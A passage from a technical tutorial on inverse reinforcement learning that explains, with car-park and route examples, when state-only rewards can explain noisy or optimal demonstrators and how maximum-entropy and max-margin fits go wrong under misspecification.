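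If every action could lead to every state, this condition would make all states equally valuable. Each choice would then depend only on the immediate reward, as Cao and colleagues claim, and a state-only reward could fit the data exactly only if the driver chose at random. In less extreme cases, the fitted driver ignores differences between chance outcomes but still plans for differences between roads. According to the appendix, the fitted reward usually isn't the demonstrator's own and may not carry over to new transition probabilities. Maximum causal entropy doesn't impose this condition on the reward, because it doesn't change the transition probabilities.

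### Two readings of the same weights

Maximum causal entropy can be justified either as moment matching, which looks for the most random policy whose feature averages match the recordings, or as maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward under which a noisy planner would most probably have produced them. Gleave and Toyer show that the two lead to the same gradient when the reward is linear. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding equivalence for discounted problems with no end point. An analyst gets the same weights either way, but the conclusions those weights support depend on the justification.

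Moment matching assumes nothing about motives, so the driver may plan, follow a habit or toss a coin. Ziebart and colleagues prove in the 2010 paper that the MCE policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all demonstrators with the observed feature averages. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the policy gives less probability to the actions the demonstrator takes. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops the method at length and describes it as matching purposeful measures of behaviour while "otherwise being as uncertain as possible".

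On this reading, a feature's weight is only a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how quickly the maximum attainable entropy would change if the required total for that feature changed. According to the 2010 paper, utilities "should be interpreted as potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions".

The same paper's helicopter test fits this reading well. Ziebart and colleagues simulated five imperfect hovering flights by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the demonstrated features. A controller optimal for the costs learned by MCE did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true costs, and often better. But the test compared the controllers, not the learned weights, and the added noise was of a kind that suits a noisy-planner model.

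Maximum likelihood assumes that the driver is a noisy planner. Zeng and colleagues make this assumption explicit by building an entropy-regularised planner into the problem. Each candidate reward then implies a policy, and the algorithm looks for the reward whose policy best fits the data. The maximum-likelihood reading also allows a nonlinear reward, such as a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument doesn't apply to nonlinear rewards, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

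Reading the weights as preferences requires the likelihood assumption. The driver who split trips evenly between the bridge and the ring road got a weight of −0.69 for the ring road. This is the correct multiplier whatever the driver was thinking, but read as a preference, it means that the driver dislikes the ring road and is drawn back to it by having two exits to choose from. If the driver were Boltzmann-rational, the same trips would imply no dislike, and a driver who tossed a coin each morning might have any preference. Matching the averages can't distinguish these drivers. A car that planned the best route for the learned weights would always take the bridge. Gleave and Toyer say only that the resemblance between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations makes it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as reward weights.

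Maximum-entropy methods also assume that the planner has one fixed temperature. Behaviour depends only on the reward divided by the temperature, so analysts usually set the temperature to 1 and let the size of the inferred weights reflect how noisy the planner is. If a driver's temperature is three times as high everywhere, every inferred weight is a third as large and the best route stays the same.

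If the noise varies from place to place, a method that assumes constant noise can infer the wrong penalty. Suppose a left turn carries a penalty of 3, so that a driver at temperature 1 turns left 5% of the time. If the driver is at temperature 3 by the end of the ring road, perhaps from tiredness, but at temperature 1 elsewhere, left turns there rise to 27%. An analyst who assumes temperature 1 throughout infers a penalty of 1 there. A car using that figure would turn left to avoid a detour with a penalty of 2, even though the driver would prefer the detour.

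### Where state-only features come in

The 2008 paper defines the reward as a weighted sum of state features, but its derivation would also work if f(ζ) counted actions. In its taxi-route application, the states were road segments whose features included the type of turn, so a state-only reward could include a dislike of left turns. The theorem in the 2010 paper uses features of states and actions. The paper's MDP case drops the actions, while its treatment of continuous control problems like the helicopter keeps an action cost. Snoswell and colleagues give separate gradients for features of states, of state-action pairs and of full transitions. The state-only form is therefore a convention in these methods, as it was in the max-margin ones.

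Zeng and colleagues recommend state-action rewards for efficient imitation and state-only rewards for transfer to new environments, because state-only rewards are insensitive to changes in the transition probabilities. But state-only features can hide a bad fit from the algorithm. In the jam-free road example, without discounting, if the driver who uses the ring road for half of all trips leaves it by the right exit 95% of the time, a model with state-only features still predicts an even split between the exits. All the state counts nevertheless match at a ring-road weight of −0.69, so the gradient is zero and the loop stops despite the bad fit.

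Adding a feature for left turns lets the model reproduce the 95%, and it also moves the weight for the ring road from −0.69 to −0.05. The state-only model had added log 2 to the value of the ring road for a free choice of exits. This driver hardly used that choice, so leaving out a preference about actions also produced a false preference about states, in the form of a negative weight on the ring road that cancelled the log 2.

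## Which behaviour a state-only reward can explain

Both families of methods can use state-action rewards, so restricting the reward to a state-only function R(s) is the analyst's choice. How much behaviour this choice rules out depends on the behavioural model and on which states the available actions lead to.

Take a driver heading for a town with two car parks, X and Y. At the last junction, action 1 leads to X and action 2 leads to Y. Action 3 is to follow the sat-nav, which leads to X or Y with probability 1/2 each. The trip then ends. This driver always follows the sat-nav, because it saves making a decision. With a state-only reward of r for the junction, x for X and y for Y, the three actions are worth

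Q(1) = r + γx

Q(2) = r + γy

Q(3) = r + γ(x + y)/2

The average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so action 3 can't be strictly best. It ties for best only when x = y, and then all three actions tie.

### When the demonstrator is optimal

The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so the useful test is whether some reward makes the demonstrated policy uniquely optimal, meaning that the demonstrated action is strictly better than every alternative in every state.

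Every deterministic policy passes this test with a state-action reward. A reward of 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for any other is enough, because a driver who deviates loses a point and cannot make it up later.

For a state-only reward, the test depends on a single list of state values v. The policy π is uniquely optimal for some R(s) exactly when there is a v such that

Σₛ′ P(s′|s,π(s)) v(s′) > Σₛ′ P(s′|s,b) v(s′)

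for every state s and every other action b. These are Ng and Russell's inequalities made strict. Any list v is available to the analyst, because the reward R(s) = v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,π(s)) v(s′) gives the policy exactly those values.

The sat-nav fails this test because its outcomes are a mixture of the other two actions' outcomes. The same argument applies to any action whose transition probabilities are a weighted average of those of other actions in the same state. It also covers the ring road's two exits, where one action duplicates the other.

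Even a deterministic policy can be impossible to explain with a state-only reward. Suppose a north junction and a south junction each have one road to X and one to Y. The driver always parks at X when coming from the north and at Y when coming from the south, because in each case the other road means turning across traffic. A state-only reward can explain either choice alone but not both, because the first requires v(X) > v(Y) and the second requires v(Y) > v(X).

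How often a state-only reward can explain a policy depends on the environment. Consider an environment with 10 states and two actions per state, where every action can lead to every state with randomly chosen probabilities. For a deterministic policy to be optimal, the state values must satisfy 10 inequalities, one per state. Only 9 numbers are free to vary, because adding a constant to every state's value changes no comparison. Each inequality corresponds to a direction in this nine-dimensional space, and ten such directions have, barring coincidences, exactly one linear relation between them. That relation rules out only 2 of the 1,024 deterministic policies, so a state-only reward is nearly always enough. With four actions per state, the same 9 numbers must satisfy 30 inequalities, so a smaller share of policies can be explained. The result may also not carry over to road networks, which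 are far from random and where many different turns lead to the same few places.

### The geometry of visits

For a given policy, let η(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of η(s,a)R(s,a) over all states and actions, which is linear in η. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to treat planning as a geometric problem. The vectors η that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every point in it is a weighted average of the points for deterministic policies.

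The total visits to each state must also equal its share of starting visits plus the discounted arrivals from other states. With 10 states and 4 actions, η has 40 entries and these balance conditions remove 10 degrees of freedom, so the polytope has 30 dimensions. In the car park example, the polytope for the choice at the junction alone is a triangle with one corner for each action.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies are exactly the corners of this polytope. Each corner has a linear function, here a state-action reward, that is higher there than at any other point. This gives the earlier result again, except that value is measured from the starting state, so policies that differ only in places the demonstrator never reaches can't be separated. For example, a driver who always takes the bridge gets the same score whichever exit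 they would have used on the ring road. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out this exception in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and show that some goals that accept several policies have no suitable state-action reward.

The expected return under a state-only reward depends only on the total visits to each state, ρ(s) = Σₐ η(s,a). Replacing η with ρ flattens the polytope. The triangle becomes a line segment from "always X" to "always Y", and the sat-nav's corner lands at the segment's midpoint.

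A policy in the interior of the flattened set is optimal only for rewards that make all policies tie. If a reward scores some other policy below the interior one, a small step from the interior point directly away from the worse policy reaches a point with a higher score, because the score is linear. That point is still in the set, because the interior point is not on the boundary, so the interior policy is not optimal. If the policy lies on a face of the set instead, only the policies on that face have to tie with it.

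Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) describe this flattened set in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Every state-only reward has an optimal policy at one of the set's corners, and every corner is optimal for some state-only reward. But some deterministic policies don't lie at corners, and several policies can share a corner, as the drivers who leave the ring road by different exits do. How many policies are affected again depends on the environment, and they also give an example in which every deterministic policy has its own corner.

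Their appendix explains why the points between corners are real policies too. A driver could toss a coin before each trip to choose between two policies, as in Abbeel and Ng's mixtures. The same visit totals are also available to a driver who decides afresh in each state. If the coin picks policy 1 with probability λ, this driver follows policy 1 in state s with probability

λρ₁(s) / (λρ₁(s) + (1 − λ)ρ₂(s))

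This is the share of visits to s that policy 1 would have contributed.

Describing states by features further limits which behaviour a reward can explain. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the only relevant feature marks whether the car is in a car park. X and Y then have the same reward under any weights, so even a driver who always parks at X is no longer uniquely optimal. A separate reward for each state would explain this driver, with x = 1 and y = 0. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) discuss how parameterised rewards rule out such explanations in *Analysis of Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Demonstrations*.

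Among the policies that a state-only reward can explain, some are optimal under more rewards than others. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares how much of the space of state-only rewards makes each policy optimal, with every reward between −1 and 1. In some environments, two deterministic policies have different shares. In the car park example, actions 1 and 2 get half each and the sat-nav gets none, because its policy is optimal only when x = y, which is a line through the square of possible rewards. An analyst who initially treats all state-only rewards as equally likely therefore expects some behaviour more than others before seeing any demonstrations.

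### Optimal demonstrators who vary their choices

A stochastic policy is optimal only if all the actions it uses in a state are tied for best. In the earlier junction example, where home is worth 10 and the jam −4, the bridge and the ring road tie only if the ring road itself has a reward of exactly −0.25. At −0.24 the driver should always take the ring road, and at −0.26 always the bridge. If the two roads tie, any split between them is optimal, so a driver who takes the ring road on 56% of trips and one who takes it on 1% give the analyst the same information.

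Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a formula for all the rewards that make a policy optimal. In its discounted form, it is

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − A(s,a) · [1 if the policy never takes a in s, otherwise 0]

where v can be any list of state values and A(s,a) any penalty of zero or more. The policy's probabilities enter only through the bracket. As Metelli and colleagues put it, what matters is whether the demonstrator plays an action and not how often.

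This makes the exact version of the model very sensitive to slips. If a driver leaves the ring road by the right exit 999 times and by the left exit once, the bracket for the left exit changes from 1 to 0. The formula then requires the left exit to be exactly as good as the right one, even if the driver took it by mistake.

State-action rewards have the same problem. If a policy can reach every state and takes every action in each state with positive probability, it is in the interior of the full 30-dimensional polytope, so only rewards that make all policies tie can explain it. If a driver picks actions 1, 2 and 3 on 10%, 10% and 80% of trips, the optimal model can explain those choices only as indifference, with or without action rewards.

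Restricting the reward to states also makes the set of explanations sensitive to small errors when the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, the demonstrated action leads to the first of two states with probability slightly above one half, but the analyst estimates that probability as slightly below one half. A reward of 1 for the first state and −1 for the second explains the behaviour under the true probabilities. Under the estimated ones, every state-only reward that explains the behaviour differs from this reward by at least 1 in some state, however small the estimation error. Metelli and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the state, the action and the time step, a small error in the transition probabilities changes the set of explanations only slightly. The analyst can then compensate for the error by slightly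 changing the reward for the demonstrated action.

### Any positive policy has a state-action reward

The maximum causal entropy model replaces the yes-or-no bracket with a measure that does depend on how often the demonstrator takes each action. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, if a policy gives every action a positive probability, then for any list of state values v there is exactly one reward under which the model produces that policy and has v as its soft value function:

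R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Checking this takes a few lines. Add the discounted value of the next state to both sides, which gives

Q_soft(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s)

If we now divide by α, take exponentials and sum over the actions, we get exp(v(s)/α), because the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by α gives v(s), so v satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward, and the softmax of Q_soft recovers the original policy.

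These equations have no other solution. Suppose another solution differs from v by at most d, and by exactly d in some state. Each Q-value includes the next state's value multiplied by γ, so the two solutions' Q-values differ by at most γd, and so do the values calculated from them. But the values in one state differ by d, so d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0. Cao and colleagues' proof uses the same idea but treats the largest and smallest differences separately.

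Conversely, the formula covers every state-action reward that explains the policy. In the entropy model, any such reward satisfies α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s), and rearranging this gives the formula.

The two terms with v are a form of potential shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing behaviour. They add v(s) to the driver's reward in state s and subtract the discounted average value of the next state. Over a whole trip, these additions and subtractions cancel except for the value of the starting state, which no decision can affect. Cao and colleagues note that Magnac and Thesmar published a similar result in economics in 2002 for a different kind of random choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the two results together and concludes that shaping of this kind remains possible however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement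 Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces, where the reward can also vary freely on events that have zero probability under the policy.

For the driver who chooses the three actions 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, the simplest explanation sets v to zero everywhere. At temperature 1, the rewards are then log 0.1, or about −2.30, for actions 1 and 2, and log 0.8, or about −0.22, for the sat-nav. Each reward is just the log of how often the driver takes that action. The same method would fit a driver who follows a habit or rolls dice, so a state-action reward that fits perfectly is no evidence that the demonstrator plans for anything.

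The theorem requires every probability to be positive. A driver who never takes action 1 would require a reward of log 0, which is minus infinity. The entropy model can approach this behaviour by increasing the penalty on action 1, but cannot reproduce it exactly.

### The test for a state-only reward

To find out when the reward can ignore the action, apply the formula to two actions a and b in the same state and subtract. If R is the same for both, it cancels along with v(s), which leaves

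α log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] v(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that a state-only reward explains the policy if and only if one list v solves these equations for all states and actions. The subtraction above proves the "only if" part. For the "if" part, substituting such a v into the formula for R(s,a) gives the same result for every action. The reward is therefore state-only, and by Theorem 1 it produces the policy.

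The left side is the temperature times the log-odds of one action over the other. The right side is the discounted difference between the average values of the states the two actions lead to. An optimal demonstrator only has to choose the action with the higher average, but how often a noisy planner chooses each action must also match the size of the difference.

In the car park example, actions 1 and 2 give

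α log(π(1)/π(2)) = γ(v(X) − v(Y))

Action 3 reaches X half the time, so compared with action 2 it gets half of that difference:

α log(π(3)/π(2)) = ½γ(v(X) − v(Y))

Combining the two gives log π(3) = ½ log π(1) + ½ log π(2), or

π(3) = √(π(1)π(2))

Under a state-only reward, the probability of following the sat-nav must therefore be the geometric mean of the other two actions' probabilities. If x = 2, y = 0, γ = 0.9 and the temperature is 1, the driver goes straight to X on 63.6% of trips, goes straight to Y on 10.5%, and follows the sat-nav on 25.9%. If the car parks are equally good, each action has a probability of 1/3.

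One third is also the highest probability that a state-only reward can give to following the sat-nav. The geometric mean of π(1) and π(2) is never larger than their ordinary average, so π(3) is at most half their sum. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, π(3) is at most a third. The driver who follows the sat-nav 80% of the time is far above this limit. He takes each of the other two actions 10% of the time, so their geometric mean is 10%. A state-action reward can explain the difference with a bonus of log 8, or about 2.08, for following the sat-nav.

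The same rule holds for other mixtures. If an action's outcome probabilities are a weighted average of those of other actions, the probability of choosing it must be the geometric mean of theirs, with the same weights. Two actions with the same outcome probabilities must be equally likely to be chosen, which is why the state-only models predicted an even split between the ring road's exits.

The equations also link choices in different states. At the north and south junctions, the odds of choosing X over Y must be equal, because both depend on the same difference v(X) − v(Y). No state-only reward can explain a driver who chooses X 80% of the time from the north and 40% from the south, even though X is a reasonable choice from either side.

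An analyst can't fix a failed fit by changing the discount factor or the temperature. As long as both are positive, changing either only multiplies the right side by a constant relative to the left, and rescaling v cancels that constant. If the discount factor is zero, the right side is zero and the only explainable policy is to choose uniformly at random.

Switching to the Boltzmann-rational model doesn't change the set of policies that a state-only reward can explain. In that model, the log-odds depend on the ordinary optimal values V⋆ in the same way, and any list of state values v can serve as V⋆ if the reward is R(s) = v(s) − γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′). For a policy in that set, the two noisy models usually give different state-only rewards.

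### Thirty numbers against nine

With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, while a state-action reward has 40. Cao and colleagues observe that the policy therefore leaves 10 numbers in the reward undetermined, the 10 state values in v.

A state-only reward has 10 numbers, but adding a constant to all of them changes no choice, so at most 9 can affect the policy. The log-odds of all policies fill a 30-dimensional space, and a state-only reward can produce only a flat slice of it with at most 9 dimensions. A policy whose action probabilities are picked at random has zero probability of lying exactly on this slice. In the car park example, the junction's policy has 2 free numbers, but only the difference between the rewards at X and Y affects it, so the explainable policies form a curve that approaches "always X"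 at one end and "always Y" at the other.

In the optimal model, by contrast, a state-only reward could make nearly every deterministic policy uniquely optimal in the random environment with two actions. The reward only had to get the direction of each preference right. For a noisy planner, it must also get the strength of each preference right, which in the same environment means fitting 10 log-odds exactly with 9 numbers.

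In the 10-state case, the missing dimensions mean that the true action probabilities must satisfy at least 21 independent equations for any state-only reward to fit them perfectly. An analyst who knows the transitions can check these equations without fitting a reward. Action frequencies from finite recordings will not satisfy them exactly, so the check has to allow for sampling error.

The slice has fewer than 9 dimensions if the actions give the demonstrator little control over where to go next. If it has only 6, then 4 of the reward's 10 numbers have no effect on behaviour, and the analyst can't recover them. Weak control therefore reduces the range of behaviour a state-only reward can explain, and makes the reward harder to identify when it does explain the behaviour.

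Cao and colleagues give a condition under which a state-only reward, when one exists, is unique up to a constant. They call two states linked if, from some common state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A also counts as linked to C. If the transitions are deterministic, or there are enough sufficiently different actions, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. In the car park example, X and Y are linked, but the junction is linked to neither because no action leads back to it. Choices at the junction can therefore reveal the difference between x and y, but they cannot reveal r.

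If the reward can depend on both state and action, the same noisy planner's behaviour always leaves one number per state undetermined. In a well-linked environment, restricting the reward to states removes almost all of this ambiguity, but it does so by assuming that the demonstrator has no preference for the actions themselves. If the driver likes having the sat-nav decide, that assumption is false and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

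### How the analyst draws the states

These limits exist because different choices lead to the same few states, and they vanish if every action in every state leads to a state that no other choice leads to. Generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time meets this condition if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Every non-empty text has exactly one last token and one text before that token, so no two choices lead to the same state.

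The equations in Theorem 5 are then easy to solve. Each next state appears only in the equations of the state before it, so the analyst can set

v(text plus token) = (α/γ) log π(token|text)

for every token. Giving each text its own v as the reward reproduces the policy exactly. For text with some maximum length, a state-only reward can therefore explain any writer who gives every token a positive probability. It does so in the same empty way as the reward α log π(a|s), because the reward for reaching each text just records how likely the writer was to choose its last token.

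An analyst can get a similar effect elsewhere by including the last action in the state. The sat-nav driver then ends up at "X by choice", "Y by choice", "X by sat-nav" or "Y by sat-nav". If the two sat-nav states have a higher reward, always following the sat-nav becomes uniquely optimal, and under the entropy model a suitable bonus reproduces the 80%. At γ = 0.9, this bonus has to be 2.31 rather than the 2.08 needed for the action itself, because it arrives one step later.

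Eysenbach and colleagues argue that adding the last action to the state lets them study state-only rewards without loss of generality. This works for a preference that is the same everywhere, such as a flat penalty on left turns, but it isn't always enough when the preference depends on where the driver acts. Suppose a left turn at either the north or the south junction leads to X, but only the southern turn crosses heavy traffic. Both turns end in the state "X after a left turn", so a state-only reward must give them the same value. To cover every R(s,a), the new state has to include the previous state as well as the last action, which can turn 10 states with 4 actions into up to 400 states.

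Whether a state-only reward can explain behaviour therefore depends on how the analyst defines the states. If Ziebart and colleagues had used junctions instead of road segments as the states of their taxi model, perhaps no state-only reward could have explained the same drivers' behaviour.

Finer states also make the model harder to refute. With only X and Y as outcomes, a sat-nav share above one third rules out every state-only reward under either noisy model. If the states also record how the driver got there, any mix of the three actions fits some state-only reward, including a mix from a driver who doesn't care where they park or how they choose.

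## What the algorithms return when no state-only reward fits

Max-margin and maximum-entropy IRL each solve an optimisation problem that has a solution for almost any behaviour. The solution has the same form whether the fit is good or bad, and neither method tests whether any allowed reward explains the recordings.

The driver always follows the sat-nav, which leads to car park X or Y with equal probability. A state-only reward makes this behaviour optimal only if it gives all three actions the same value. With a noisy planner, no state-only reward can make the driver follow the sat-nav on more than a third of trips. For simplicity, from here on we ignore discounting, set the temperature to 1, and write d for the reward at X minus the reward at Y.

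### Ties, slack and mixtures

For this driver, Ng and Russell's linear program allows only rewards with x = y, all of which make every margin zero. With a penalty on the size of the reward, the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. Without the penalty, all rewards with x = y score the same, and the solver may return any of them. Either way, the driver appears not to mind where they park, which may be wrong.

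Maximum margin planning requires the sat-nav to outscore each direct road by a margin, say 1, with slack making up any shortfall. The slack needed here is 1 + |d|/2, where d is the difference between the two car parks' weights. Any difference increases the slack, so the method sets both weights to zero, which leaves a slack of 1.

Positive slack doesn't prove that the reward class is wrong, because the amount of slack also depends on C, the weight on slack in Ratliff and colleagues' objective. For a driver who always takes the direct road to X, a single training example with C = 1 gives d = 1 and leaves a slack of 0.5, although a state-only reward explains this driver perfectly. Raising C to 2 removes that slack. The sat-nav driver's slack stays at 1 for any C, so refitting with a larger C can help tell the two cases apart.

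Slack can also hide a real preference. Suppose three roads lead to three car parks, and a noisy driver picks them on 40%, 30% and 30% of trips. The MCE model fits this exactly, with a reward 0.29 higher at the first car park than at the other two. In maximum margin planning, raising the first car park's reward by 0.1 reduces the slack by 0.1 on 40% of the trips but increases it by 0.1 on the other 60%, so the three rewards stay equal. Ziebart and colleagues criticised the method for cases like this, where no single policy is much better than the others, and noted that noise often produces them. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* likewise contrasts its own method with Ratliff and colleagues', which lacks Fisher consistency, so even under ideal learning conditions it may not find the behaviour that is best by its own standard.

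Abbeel and Ng's loop returns a mixture of policies that matches the sat-nav driver's visits exactly but ignores the sat-nav, which the driver follows on every trip. Suppose the loop starts from the policy "always X". The driver visits Y more often than that policy does, so the first weights are −0.71 for X and 0.71 for Y, and the best policy for them is "always Y". The driver's totals lie exactly halfway between those of the two policies, so no weights can score the driver above both, and the loop stops. In the resulting mixture, a coin toss before each trip decides whether to drive straight to X or straight to Y.

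The weights are no more reliable. For their driving tests, Abbeel and Ng listed the weights that had generated the policy they picked. An analyst who did the same here and picked the last policy would report a preference for Y, or an equally strong preference for X if the loop had started from "always Y". The starting policy is random, so the direction of the reported preference is random too. The stopping rule doesn't reveal this problem, because the lead also falls to zero for a driver who really does prefer one car park, once the loop has found a policy that matches.

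### Right car parks, wrong actions

In the car park example, maximum causal entropy IRL with a state-only reward can only produce policies in which the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio

e^d : 1 : e^(d/2)

The fitted policy is the member of this family closest to the driver's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradient for d is the observed share of trips that end at X minus the predicted share. The fit therefore depends only on where the trips end, and three very different drivers get the same answer:

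| What the driver does | Trips ending at X | Inferred d | Predicted share of each action | Log loss of the fit | Lowest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the sat-nav | 50% | 0 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Splits evenly between actions 1 and 2 | 50% | 0 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Chooses all three actions equally often | 50% | 0 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The prediction is right only for the third driver. For the first, it gives two-thirds of the probability to actions the driver never takes. An analyst could not tell the drivers apart from the training curve, because for all three the gradient reaches zero and the log loss per trip is log 3, or about 1.10. No recording can make the algorithm fail outright, because the model gives every recording some probability.

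### A reversed preference

In these three cases, the method finds no preference between the car parks. It can also find the opposite of the real one. Suppose the driver values Y above X by 1, but action 2, the direct road to Y, carries a penalty of 2 for a difficult turn. Setting the reward at X to zero gives

Q(1) = 0

Q(2) = 1 − 2 = −1

Q(3) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The exponentials of these values are 1, 0.368 and 1.649, which add up to 3.017. Dividing by that total gives choice probabilities of about 33%, 12% and 55%. Half of the sat-nav trips also end at X, so the driver parks there on about 60.5% of all trips (33.1% + 27.3%).

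A state-only fit has to match that figure. With u = e^(d/2), the condition is

(u² + u/2) / (u² + u + 1) = 0.605

0.395u² − 0.105u − 0.605 = 0

The positive solution is u ≈ 1.377, so d = 2 log u ≈ 0.64. The driver prefers Y by 1, but the method infers that the driver prefers X by 0.64. It predicts the driver will choose the three actions on 44%, 23% and 32% of trips. These predictions understate the use of the sat-nav but exactly match the visits to both car parks.

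The sat-nav sends equal numbers of trips to X and Y, so the fit favours whichever direct road the driver takes more often. If the turn's penalty is below 1, the inferred preference has the right sign but is too weak. At 1 it disappears, and above 1 it reverses.

The mistake matters once conditions change. Suppose the city installs a traffic light that removes the penalty. The driver now parks at Y on 66% of trips, while the fitted model still predicts 40%. A car that plans for the inferred reward drives to X every time.

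### When the weights grow without limit

A maximum-entropy fit can also have no finite solution, because at a fixed temperature the model can approach deterministic behaviour only by increasing the rewards.

For a driver who always takes the direct road to X, the model predicts that action on 92% of trips when d = 5 and on 99.3% when d = 10. Every increase in d improves the likelihood, so there is no best value. For the driver who always follows the sat-nav, the best fit is d = 0. Both drivers are deterministic, but the weights grow without limit only for the driver whose behaviour a state-only reward can explain.

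More generally, the weights stay finite if the demonstrator's feature totals lie inside the set of totals that policies can achieve. If the totals lie on the edge of that set, at least some weights grow without limit, because the demonstrator is optimal for some reward that doesn't make all policies tie, and scaling that reward up always improves the fit. "Always X" is at one end of the line segment from the last section, and the sat-nav policy is at its midpoint. If the analyst adds a feature for following the sat-nav, that policy moves to a corner of the set, and the new feature's weight has no finite best value.

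Small samples from a noisy driver can have the same effect. If the driver takes the direct road to X on 64% of trips, there is a 10% chance that all five recorded trips use that road, and the likelihood then has no maximum either.

Analysts prevent this by penalising large weights, capping them or stopping the training early. The size of the inferred preference then depends on that choice. For the driver who always takes the road to X, subtracting 0.005d² from the average log-likelihood gives an inferred preference of d = 4.8, and a penalty one-tenth as strong gives 8.2. Max-margin methods avoid the problem because they already limit the weights with a cap or a penalty.

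### Why a demonstrator's choices vary

The noisy-planner models treat all inconsistent behaviour as random choice with odds that depend on the reward. People are inconsistent for other reasons, and fitting the model then attributes the effects of those reasons to the reward.

Some inconsistency is simply error. Suppose a driver wants to park at X but is distracted on one trip in ten and picks an action at random. The driver then chooses X 93.3% of the time and each of the other two actions 3.3% of the time, and the entropy fit gives d ≈ 4.75. It would give the same figure whether the driver barely preferred X or would hate to end up at Y, because these slips don't depend on what is at stake. Under the softmax rule, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, so the fit treats the rate of slips as a measure of how strong the preference is.

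Other errors are systematic. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never. Steinhardt and Evans modelled her as optimal apart from softmax noise and used Bayesian inference to estimate how much she cared about the task. After six days of waiting, the inferred probability that she didn't care was very high. When she did the task, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because a high level of noise had become the likelier explanation for the whole sequence. Under a second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight), the probability that she didn't care never became high.

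People also randomise on purpose. A courier who carries cash may vary the route so that it is hard to follow, taking the road to X on 70% of trips and the road to Y on 30%. If those are the only two roads, the MCE model gives d = log(7/3), or about 0.85. The model suits this driver unusually well because it assumes that the demonstrator values randomness. But the entropy term represents that value, and an analyst who keeps only the reward discards it. A car that plans optimally for the reward drives to X every day, which makes its route easy to predict.

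Behaviour can look random when the demonstrator knows something the analyst doesn't. Suppose X has free spaces on 60% of days, and a driver who hears on the radio whether X has spaces goes straight there when it does and to Y when it doesn't. An analyst with no record of the radio reports sees a 60/40 split and infers a preference for X of about 0.61. The driver only wants a space, but a car using the inferred reward would go to X even when it is full.

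The demonstrator may also know less than the analyst assumes. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that models the person as fully informed infers that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Someone who repeatedly resets forgotten passwords may appear to enjoy doing so.

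Steinhardt and Evans warn that an analyst can make a similar mistake about which actions are possible. If the driver's car has no sat-nav and the analyst doesn't know this, a state-action model will infer that the driver dislikes sat-navs, and the inferred dislike will grow without limit unless the model has a penalty on its weights.

Finally, the recordings may come from several people. Suppose one driver strongly prefers X (d = 4) and another strongly prefers Y (d = −4). A state-only reward fits each driver exactly. When their trips are pooled in equal numbers, they split 44%, 44% and 12%. No state-only reward explains this split, and the fitted d is zero, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the drivers don't mind where they park.

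Pooling is hard to avoid because, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, short snapshots of many people are much easier to get than long records of one person. In snapshots, two people who act differently may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to opinion polls that question new people each time. If a candidate gains 2 points, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Even long records can have systematic gaps. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam the reading was for.

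### Checking the fit

An analyst can check directly for a bad fit with the linear equations from the last section, which relate the log-odds of the actions to one unknown value per state. If no values solve the equations exactly, least squares finds the values that come closest, and the remaining errors show which choices the state-only reward can't explain.

For the driver with the difficult turn, the log-odds of actions 1 and 3 against action 2 are 1 and 1.5. A state-only reward needs them to be d and d/2. No choice of d gives both, and the mismatch comes to

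log π(3) − ½(log π(1) + log π(2)) = 1

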